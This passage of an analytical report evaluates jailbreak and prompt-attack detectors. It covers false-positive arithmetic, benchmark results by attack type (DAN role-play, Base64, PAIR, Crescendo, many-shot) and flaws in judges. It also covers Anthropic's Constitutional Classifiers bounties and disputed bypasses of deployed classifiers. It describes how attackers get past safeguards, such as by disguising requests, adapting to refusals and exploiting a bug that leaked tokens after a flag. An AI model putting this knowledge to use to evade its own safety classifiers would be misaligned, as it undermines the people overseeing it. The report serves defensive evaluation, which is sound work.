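Attacks are far rarer in ordinary traffic than in a benchmark. The earlier calculation for Prompt Guard used an assumed rate of one attack per thousand messages, but the true rate could be much lower. If a service received a million messages, 100 of them attacks, a detector that catches 95% of attacks would catch about 95 of them.

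| False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | About 500 | 16% |

The last column follows from a short formula:

share of flags that are attacks = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of messages that are attacks, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate. When π is tiny, F matters far more than D. In the first row, a perfect detection rate would catch only five more attacks and leave the 9,999 false flags unchanged.

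So it makes sense for a developer to first decide how many false flags are acceptable, set each detector's threshold to match, and then compare how many attacks each one catches. If the stricter threshold lowered detection from 95% to 80%, the service would miss 15 more attacks but wrongly flag about 9,500 fewer harmless messages. That could be worthwhile when the attacks seek insults, but not when they seek help making nerve agents.

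Small tests can't confirm very low false positive rates. A detector that wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless prompts has about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 1,000 (0.997^1000). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need about 6,000 harmless prompts with no flags.

The share of unsafe prompts in a test also affects scores that combine the two kinds of error, such as F1. Islam and colleagues trained one version of their guard, ARBITER, on the WildGuardMix dataset, then tested it on held-out prompts from that dataset and on ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts. It did slightly better on ToxicChat, catching 87.9% of unsafe prompts instead of 86.3% and flagging 5.2% of safe ones instead of 6.2%. But its F1 score fell from 88.9 to 68.8, because only about one ToxicChat prompt in 14 is unsafe, so safe prompts made up a much larger share of those it flagged.

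On WildJailbreak, a public test set in which attacks outnumber harmless prompts by more than nine to one, 99.2% of ARBITER's flags were correct. It caught 96.2% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the harmless prompts. At the same rates, if only one message in 10,000 were an attack, about 0.1% of its flags would be correct.

### Results by attack

In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared their own detector with three existing ones on each kind of attack separately. They applied nine kinds of attack to 160 harmful requests and added prompts from WildJailbreak. Their detector, also called GuardrailAgent, uses a language model to compare each prompt with stored jailbreaks and with summaries of known strategies, then checks the answer in a similar way.

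The table shows detection rates, in percent, for some of the attacks. AIM and DevMode are role-play prompts of the DAN type. The PAIR prompts were developed against ChatGLM3-6B, one of three older, weakly protected models in the test. An attack counts as detected if the detector flags the prompt or the answer, but Prompt Guard reads only prompts.

| Detector | AIM | DevMode | Base64 | PAIR | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts flagged |
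|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 100 | 100 | 0 | 34.4 | 43.8 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 55.2 | 40.4 | 0 | 54.4 | 49.2 | 2.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 49.0 | 64.8 | 100 | 66.9 | 54.0 | 0.1 |
| GuardrailAgent | 100 | 100 | 98.1 | 75.6 | 87.5 | 1.6 |

Prompt Guard caught all the role-play prompts and none of the encoded ones, as one would expect from a detector that looks for the form of an attack. Llama Guard 4 missed about half of the AIM prompts but flagged everything in Base64. It may have decoded the requests, or it may flag Base64 strings regardless of their content. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions and role-play, such as a request for help with an email to a professor, so they don't show whether Llama Guard 4 would also flag a harmless Base64 message.

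GuardrailAgent caught the most attacks overall, but it flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. At those rates, a million harmless messages would produce about 16,000 false flags instead of 1,000. The comparison is rough, because Llama Guard 4 flagged only one of the 1,000 harmless prompts in the test. The researchers ran the other detectors at their default settings, and Llama Guard 4 might have caught many more attacks if they had lowered its threshold until it flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts as well. GuardrailAgent is also slow, taking 6.8 seconds on average to check a prompt and another 3.6 to check an answer.

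In one test, output checks caught few of the attacks that input checks had missed. Chang and colleagues selected the attacks that had produced harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B. Llama Guard 4's input check missed 40.8% of these prompts, and its output check caught only 13.7% of those it had missed. GuardrailAgent's input check missed 13.7%, and its output check caught 15.9% of those. These were the hardest cases, since the input checks had already removed the easy ones. But AutoDefense, which checks only answers and was therefore tested on all the selected attacks, caught only 47.3%.

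### Who chooses the rivals

In all of these comparisons, researchers tested their own detector and also chose which other detectors to include and how to set them up. Chang and colleagues cite the first version of Prompt Guard, from 2024, although its successor did much better in Meta's tests. Most of their attacks come from JailbreakRadar, which some of them helped to build.

A detector's score can vary widely from one team's test to another's. In tests by Lin and colleagues, GuardReasoner flagged 24–38% of harmless prompts from AlpacaEval and IFEval, two sets of ordinary instructions. In the SelfGrader tests, it flagged 1.5% of the AlpacaEval prompts. The teams may have used different versions or settings of GuardReasoner.

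Results can be inconsistent even within a single paper. Zhang and colleagues ran Prompt Guard on the same 600 multi-turn attack prompts while protecting different models. It let through none of them when the protected model was Llama-3-8B, 41% when it was Vicuna-13B and 100% when it was Qwen2.5-7B. Prompt Guard has no access to the protected model, so these figures should be identical. Either the set-up changed or there is an error, so the results can't be used as evidence for or against Prompt Guard.

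### The four families against five kinds of detector

Few tests report results for the four families separately. Peng and colleagues tested Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking and Crescendo, but the rates they report are averages over these and three other attacks, labeled "six-attack average" in the table. "Untested" marks a pairing that none of these tests measured.

| Detector | DAN and role-play | Skeleton Key | Many-shot | Crescendo |
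|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Untested | Six-attack average: success cut more than 15-fold | Six-attack average only | Six-attack average only |
| Input classifiers | Llama Guard caught 44% of forum prompts, WildGuard 97%, Prompt Guard 100% | Six-attack average: success cut by 99.6% | Unmodified attack never got past Llama Guard 2 | Six-attack average only |
| Output classifiers | Llama Guard cut success on Vicuna-13B from 47% to 25% | Untested | Untested | Gemini's filter caught two answers; no rate |
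| Activation probes | Untested | Untested | Untested | In five conversations, earlier turns made a harmful answer look more harmless |
| Conversation-level detectors | Untested | Untested | Untested | Rule-based scoring caught none; CrescendoX still succeeded 81–84% of the time against NBF |

The six-attack averages come from rules and a classifier that Peng and colleagues had already updated with one example of each attack. This makes the averages good evidence that a detector can quickly learn a known attack, but weak evidence of how well it handles attacks that are new to it.

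Llama Guard 2 blocked the standard many-shot attack, which fills the prompt with openly harmful text, every time. The researchers therefore had to modify the attack before they could test anything else against it. Llama Guard 2 can read only 8,192 tokens, so their system cut the middle out of longer prompts. Presumably the examples left at either end were enough for Llama Guard 2 to detect the attack.

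NBF is a guardrail designed for multi-turn attacks. In the MT-JailBench tests, Zhang and colleagues ran CrescendoX, their strengthened version of Crescendo, against two models with and without NBF. With NBF, the attack's success rate was 84.1% on Llama 3 70B, down from 88.7%, and 81.1% on GPT-4o, down from 84.3%. Conf-Guard looked more promising because it usually stayed within its guaranteed limit on unfamiliar strategies, including Crescendo.

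### When the judge is wrong

A test that counts successful attacks is only as accurate as the judge that decides which attacks succeeded. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight existing judges in *JailMeter*. They applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions, collected GPT-4o mini's answers, removed the obvious refusals and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. They counted an attack as a success only if the model had understood the question and answered it completely. Of the 330 labelled answers, 73 (22%) met that standard.

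The table compares four judges with these labels. The last column is the attack success rate that each judge would have reported.

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes recognised | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 98.6% | 92% |
| HarmBench | 79.7% | 80.8% | 34% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.9% | 25.7% | 8% |
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 94.5% | 22% |

A researcher could therefore have reported a success rate of 92% or 8% on nearly the same answers. JailbreakRadar's judge tended to count any answer that sounded willing as a success, even if it didn't contain what the attacker wanted.

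Accuracy hides some of these failures. One judge, which relies on Llama Guard, labelled every attack unsuccessful and was still right 77.9% of the time. The judging method from the DAN study also recognised no successful attacks when Huang and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o mini, although Shen and colleagues had found that it matched their own labels on 89.8% of a sample.

JailMeter tries to remove the material that confuses other judges, such as warnings and role-play. It splits the answer into pieces and extracts those that seem relevant to the original question. Two language-model agents then score the selection for relevance (r) and conciseness (c), and the system combines the scores:

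quality = r − β(1 − c)

The constant β sets the penalty for unnecessary text. The system revises its selection until the quality stops improving or it reaches a limit, and a final agent judges only the remaining text. That agent's accuracy was 87.9% when it judged whole answers and 97.3% with the full procedure.

JailMeter had an advantage because its inventors also wrote the rule for labelling the answers. The other judges were built around different definitions of a successful attack, so some of their "errors" are disagreements about the definition. Under JailMeter's rule, an answer that gives half of a dangerous procedure counts as a failed attack, but a developer might reasonably want a detector to catch it. The test set also left out obvious refusals, which most judges handle easily, so they should be more accurate in ordinary use.

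Judge errors can also affect which attacks a detector is tested on. Chang and colleagues used StrongREJECT to select the successful jailbreaks for their test of output checks. If it missed as many successes there as it did in Huang and colleagues' test, most of the harmful answers were left out of the comparison.

### Attacks the detector has already seen

A detector can score well by recognising attacks from its training data. GuardrailAgent doesn't train on examples in the usual sense, but it compares new prompts with about 2,400 stored ones. Many of these came from the DAN collection, which Chang and colleagues also cite as the source of AIM and DevMode. Its perfect scores on those two attacks therefore come close to measuring only whether it can match prompts it has already stored. Its 30 stored summaries also covered the papers that introduced PAIR and several of the other attacks. It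 still did worse on PAIR, probably because PAIR rewrites each prompt and leaves less repeated wording to match.

The researchers also started GuardrailAgent with nothing stored and let it learn only from attacks that its output check had caught. Its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts. This is a fairer test of how it would handle new attacks, though the later attacks used the same methods as the earlier ones.

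A detector may miss many more unsafe prompts in a dataset it wasn't trained on. The version of ARBITER trained on ToxicChat missed 9.7% of unsafe prompts in ToxicChat's own test set but 36.3% of those in WildGuardMix. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) reports a narrower test, in which a detector that reads the model's internal state was given harmful goals not used to calibrate it. Performance fell only slightly in most cases, but the goals came in familiar disguises, and new disguises would probably be harder to detect.

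### Attacks that don't respond

Most benchmark attacks are written in advance and don't change in response to the detector. In the main SelfGrader comparison, every guard received the same forum, Bengali and multi-turn prompts, and the researchers tailored the other attacks to the protected model. They separately tested attacks that adapt to the guard.

A real attacker can reword a blocked request and try again. If a detector catches 95% of a fixed set of attacks, the attacker needs to find only one prompt like the 5% it misses, and can then reuse it. A high score on fixed attacks is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement. Human red-teaming is a harder test because people keep changing their approach.

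### Harmless requests that detectors block

The false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless prompts the tester chooses. Zhang and colleagues used four kinds in the SelfGrader tests: school maths problems, programming tasks, the general instructions in AlpacaEval, and prompts from OR-Bench, which sound dangerous but aren't. The table shows the percentage of each that the guards flagged when protecting Llama-3-8B.

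| Guard | Maths | Programming | General instructions | Dangerous-sounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Llama Guard, reading prompts | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Llama Guard, reading answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| GuardReasoner, reading prompts | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| SelfDefend | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 21.0 |
| SelfGrader | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 6.3 |

The same guard could perform very differently on a service for programmers than on a helpline for drug users. Checking answers caused fewer false positives than checking prompts, presumably because a harmless answer shows that an alarming question was innocent. The false-positive figure for answers leaves out harmless questions that the model itself refused.

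A detector can look much better on an easy test than on a hard one. Llama Guard 4 flagged one of Chang and colleagues' 1,000 harmless prompts, but about 7% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions with violent words, such as how to kill a computer process. The 7% is calculated from results quoted by Islam and colleagues. Llama Guard 4 detected 77.5% of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, and 90.1% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged about 17 of the 250 safe prompts.

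False positive rates can be much higher on harder test sets. AprielGuard caught 96% of the attacks in WildJailbreak but also flagged 31% of the harmless prompts, many of which use the same disguises as the attacks. ARBITER's false positive rate ranged from about 5% on XSTest and ToxicChat to 38% on a dataset called AEGIS 2.0. When Islam and colleagues trained it on AEGIS 2.0 instead, its rate on that dataset fell to 13%. The two training sets were probably labelled by different standards of what is unsafe, so some of the 38% may be prompts that the first set's labellers would have called unsafe.

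Harmless role-play is a known source of false positives. GuardrailAgent, for example, flagged a prompt that asked the model to act as a travel guide and plan a day in Rome, because the prompt resembled a stored "jailbreak" from the DAN collection. Judging by the published excerpt, the stored prompt was also a request for a travel itinerary. Shen and colleagues had identified jailbreaks mostly by users' and websites' labels, so a wrong label in their collection could have led another group's detector to block a harmless prompt.

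There is less evidence on how detectors perform by topic. Islam and colleagues report ARBITER's F1 score for each category of WildGuardMix. It was highest for hate speech and defamation (100), close to 99 for cyberattacks and violence, and lowest for social stereotypes (86.6), with sexual content at 88.1 and private information about individuals at 89.8. Stereotypes and privacy may be harder because the same question can be harmful or legitimate depending on who asks and why. But both missed attacks and false flags lower F1, so a low score doesn't prove that ARBITER blocks too many harmless questions on a topic.

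What counts as a false positive also depends on the operator's rules. A hospital would consider almost all blocks on medical exam questions errors, but a company whose chatbot shouldn't give medical advice might want them. When Zhang and colleagues gave SelfGrader new example grades that treated medical questions as forbidden, the share of questions it blocked from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 0.4% to 94.3%, while false positives on general instructions stayed at 1.4%.

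For languages other than English, these tests measure only missed attacks. WildGuard's input check let through 3.3% of the forum jailbreaks but 80.6% of harmful prompts in Bengali, and Llama Guard's let through 95.2% of the Bengali prompts. The sets of harmless prompts included no Bengali, so the results don't show how often these checks would block ordinary questions in Bengali.

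## What human red-teaming and live deployment show

### What paid attackers find

A red team is a group of people who attack a system so that its developer can find and fix its weaknesses. Developers pay them by the hour or through a bounty, which rewards only successful attacks. Red-teaming differs from running a prepared list of prompts because red-teamers read each refusal and try something else. In the Conf-Guard tests, human-written attacks succeeded far more often than machine-written ones.

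People also find faults in parts of a system that benchmarks leave out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme in which one participant seemed to have completely bypassed Anthropic's new detectors. The detectors had flagged the answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag. A benchmark that recorded only the detectors' decisions would have counted those answers as blocked.

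When a red team finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret. The system may be strong, the attackers may have had too little time, skill or incentive, or the rules may have set a very high standard for success. Anthropic has published enough about its classifiers to examine each possibility.

### How Anthropic built the first Constitutional Classifiers

The classifiers are meant specifically to stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice who wants to make such a weapon needs reliable, detailed help with many separate steps and can't check the answers. A jailbreak that works on only one question is therefore much less useful to that person than a universal one.

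The name comes from the "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The version for chemical weapons forbids content about buying and purifying restricted chemicals, but allows explaining school chemistry and naming common medicines. The developers turn this list into a detector in three steps.

1. A model without safety training writes questions for every category on the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
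2. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones, including long prompts and multi-turn conversations.
3. The developers add a pool of ordinary harmless material and train two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output.

If a new danger appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new data, without waiting to collect real attacks.

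The output classifier has to judge an answer before the model has finished it. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Once the system has stopped an answer, a lower estimate later on can't restart it. Training takes this into account by gradually replacing the current estimate with the highest one so far:

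p_t = (1 − ω)·σ(z_t) + ω·max(σ(z_1), …, σ(z_t))

Here z_t is the classifier's raw score after token t, σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Suppose the estimates for a harmless answer are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. At the start of training, p after the third token is 0.3, which is fairly close to the correct value of 0. Near the end of training, p is 0.9 at the same token, because the loss still penalizes the brief spike at the second token. This is appropriate because a spike that large could cut off a harmless answer in live use.

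The input classifier partly protects the output classifier by learning to block prompts meant to set up a code with the model, since the output classifier might not be able to decode the answers.

### The first bounty

Sharma and colleagues recruited attackers through HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Each had to get answers to ten questions about the four kinds of weapon, and a successful jailbreak could earn up to $15,000. The researchers told the attackers how the system worked.

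A language model graded the answers against lists of key points that it had drawn up from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it scored at least half of the unprotected model's average. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions by this standard, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

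Even the partial successes may have been weaker than they looked. Most of the strongest reports exploited the grading. Some answers earned points by being very long, and some questions had become so vague that answering them was nearly harmless. The grader also had trouble telling general knowledge from usable instructions, so it could have scored answers too high or too low.

To relate these results to real danger, the researchers assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process, based on the best participant. If the process had ten steps and each required a detailed answer, the attacker would have about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of getting all ten. But this simple model treats the steps as independent, and a real attacker could also look for a missing step in a textbook or ask another model.

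The paper's headline figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate. The researchers counted activity in usage logs and adjusted it using participants' own reports, which gave a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour. Pay varied widely between participants, but the average is low for skilled security work, so some of the best attackers may not have taken part. Participants also had no financial reason to look for a stronger attack once the answers they obtained were half as detailed as the unprotected model's.

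In other ways, the participants had an easier task than a criminal would. For most of the programme, they could find out which of their answers had passed and then try again. Someone trying to make a weapon would have no expert to tell them which answers were good.

The system's most important limitation is that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The bounty is good evidence that a very strict detector can withstand thousands of hours of attacks, but a company couldn't offer customers a product that refused nearly half of their requests.

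### A version that people could use

Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version to detect requests about chemical weapons. In an automated test, the protected model blocked over 95% of jailbreaks built with techniques left out of the main training process, while the unprotected model blocked 14%. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

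These figures make the system look practical, but the bounty participants never attacked this version. When the researchers applied the same improvements to the bounty's wider range of subjects, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. The 0.38% rate may therefore be low partly because this version covers a single subject.

The researchers also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts to compare the layers of defence. The attack success rate was about 16% on a model with no safety training, 14% on the safety-trained model, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The classifiers provided most of the protection. Even the model with no safety training rarely gave a useful answer, because the participants had disguised their questions so heavily that many were no longer asking for the information they wanted.

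In February 2025 Anthropic opened a less restrictive version of the prototype to the public for about a week. A few participants got past every level of the challenge, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak. The prototype had withstood the earlier bounty, but enough people could beat a usable version in a short time.

### The 2026 version

Further paid testing found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities" in a system of the original design, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses this term for attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Four of the attacks got answers to all eight, and the testers who found them reported spending 27 hours on average.

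One cause was that the output classifier checked answers without the questions, so it could miss answers that were harmful in context. Anthropic replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, along with the conversation so far. Red-teamers found one attack that got this system to answer all eight questions, and it took them 100 hours to find.

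Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to hard science questions, on which Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Its score fell to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage. The later Claude models that Zhu and colleagues tested lost much less of their ability.

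The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the original pair. To reduce the cost, the researchers first put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that only about 10% of traffic reached the larger one. In the final version, an activation probe takes the place of the small classifier. It checks every exchange at almost no cost and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

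z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the larger classifier gives it −3, the combined score is −0.25, so the exchange isn't flagged, assuming a threshold of zero. As in Google's combination of a probe with Gemini, the larger classifier can't correct a probe score that is too low.

The table compares the four systems. "Relative cost" is the computation each one adds, with the original design set at 100.

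| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

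The reduction in compute is large and easy to measure. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's summary suggests, because the summary compares the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. In the researchers' own measurements, the original design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the final version refused about a third less. The two versions in between refused even less than the final one.

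The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded its decisions without acting on them. At that rate, it would have refused 500 of every million requests, some of which may have been real attacks. The refusals probably wouldn't affect all users equally, since the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

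The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the newer systems. If the final version were as weak as the original design, red-teamers would find about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also differed in their questions, bounty terms and protected models. Taken together, though, the three newer systems seem harder to break than the original.

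Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Bounty participants found no attack that got the two-classifier version to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty result alone would have made Anthropic's system look stronger than it was.

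### What outsiders have found

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product. Outside researchers have more often reported that defences fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks got past published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that its experts had needed much longer to find them in some newer systems.

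The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, has covertly tested chatbots. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the office's testers used four tests and two scenarios on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four chatbots first refused, then gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. There were too few tests to estimate a success rate, but they indicate that a chatbot may still provide harmful information after refusing at first.

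These findings support the claim that every detector can be beaten, since one successful attack proves it for a given system. They are weaker evidence about how much protection a detector gives. A detector that an expert can beat in seven hours may still stop most attackers. The evidence that detectors make attacks take more effort comes from recorded hours, which depend on participants' honesty, their skill and how long they had already practised on similar systems.

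Much of the public evidence on the newest models consists of success rates, like those in the GPT-6 Astra system card and Gray Swan's tracker. These rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how long an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak.

### The bypass of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented dispute over a deployed detector began in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on its answers). When a classifier triggers, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions and that over 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

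Soon after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model and published screenshots that appeared to show it giving useful information about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The company said the method had worn down the model's own refusals but had not defeated the separate classifiers.

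Both sides could be partly right. A jailbreak usually means getting a model to say what it has been trained to refuse. Anthropic used a narrower definition, which requires the model to give serious help with a dangerous activity. Outsiders can't easily settle the factual dispute, because one side offered screenshots and the other relied on its private logs.

The second case had much larger consequences. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and reported it. On 12 June, after the report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

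Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

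The Amazon researchers bypassed the detector, but on this evidence an attacker would have gained very little from doing so. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which badly needed to restore access to its main product. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

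Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99% of cases. But the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, and an attacker who knows about the fix would try a different one.

Anthropic had said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. The Amazon report is consistent with this, because a method that unlocks one kind of task isn't universal, but it shows that a model can still have narrower jailbreaks when testers have found no universal one.

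### Deciding which bypasses matter

Anthropic's defence relies on a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still hasn't reached anything dangerous. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing it would frustrate honest users.

In July, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to block, which divides requests into four groups.

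| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk, but with legitimate uses | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block for now |
| Low-risk, with some harmful uses | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large share as a margin |
| Harmless | Debugging, or installing security updates | Allow, apart from mistakes |

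Under the rule for high-risk work, Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the work no matter who asks, so false claims of permission like those in the Talos logs should make no difference. The rule also denies professional testers a useful tool until Anthropic has a better way to identify them.

The same post proposes a 0-to-4 scale for jailbreak severity. It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Reviewers may raise the total if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it.

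A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do has a severity of zero, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every security scanner can find the flaw. By this rule, the Amazon bypass would probably score zero.

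The scale matters because a government deciding whether to withdraw a product needs to distinguish a jailbreak that produces a rude poem from one that produces a working cyberweapon. But a developer that calls only severe cases "real" jailbreaks can report a nearly perfect record while its detectors often fail in smaller ways. Anthropic drafted the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google after its own dispute. The results will be more convincing if people outside those companies do the scoring.

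The choice of baseline can also hide gradual change. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, each jailbreak adds little to what attackers can already do, even as the abilities available to them keep growing.

### Account bans, monitoring and repair

Red-team figures leave out some defences that a real attacker would face. Bounty participants can keep trying after the classifiers have blocked them hundreds of times, while an ordinary customer who did the same might lose their account.

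Banning accounts could make jailbreaks much harder to find. In tests of Anthropic's original design, red-teamers sent about 53,000 queries for every high-risk vulnerability they found. As a hypothetical example, if the classifiers flagged a tenth of an attacker's queries and the provider closed an account after 100 flags, each account would last for 1,000 queries, and the attacker would need about 53 accounts to find one such vulnerability. A skilled attacker could use fewer queries or develop the method on another company's model first. Bans also don't stop someone from using a jailbreak that another person has shared, because it may work on the first attempt.

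Monitoring can find attacks that the live classifiers missed, though by then the attacker already has the answer. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, which allows it to search past conversations when it learns of a new method. It did such a review after Pliny's claim and reported no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce dangerous material. That is somewhat reassuring, but the better an attack is disguised, the more likely a later search is to miss it.

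Fixing a jailbreak depends on someone reporting it. Anthropic has opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe cases, it promises to begin deploying temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. In the less severe Amazon case, Anthropic had a new classifier ready within 18 days of the government's order, though it was under exceptional pressure at the time, with its newest models offline.

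A report about another jailbreak suggests that fixes don't always last. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a security researcher working with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described seven jailbreaks of large language models in July. The jailbreaks produced information about firebombs, illegal drugs and uranium enrichment, and two of them worked on Claude. Anthropic marked both as resolved. A few days before Anthropic's stock-market listing, the researcher found that one of them still worked with the same prompts, then received no answer from the company.

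This is one researcher's account of one jailbreak, and it leaves unclear whether the repair failed, a later update undid it, or Anthropic judged the output too minor to block. A developer can detect the first two problems by keeping every reported jailbreak in a test set and rerunning the whole set whenever it changes a model or a classifier.
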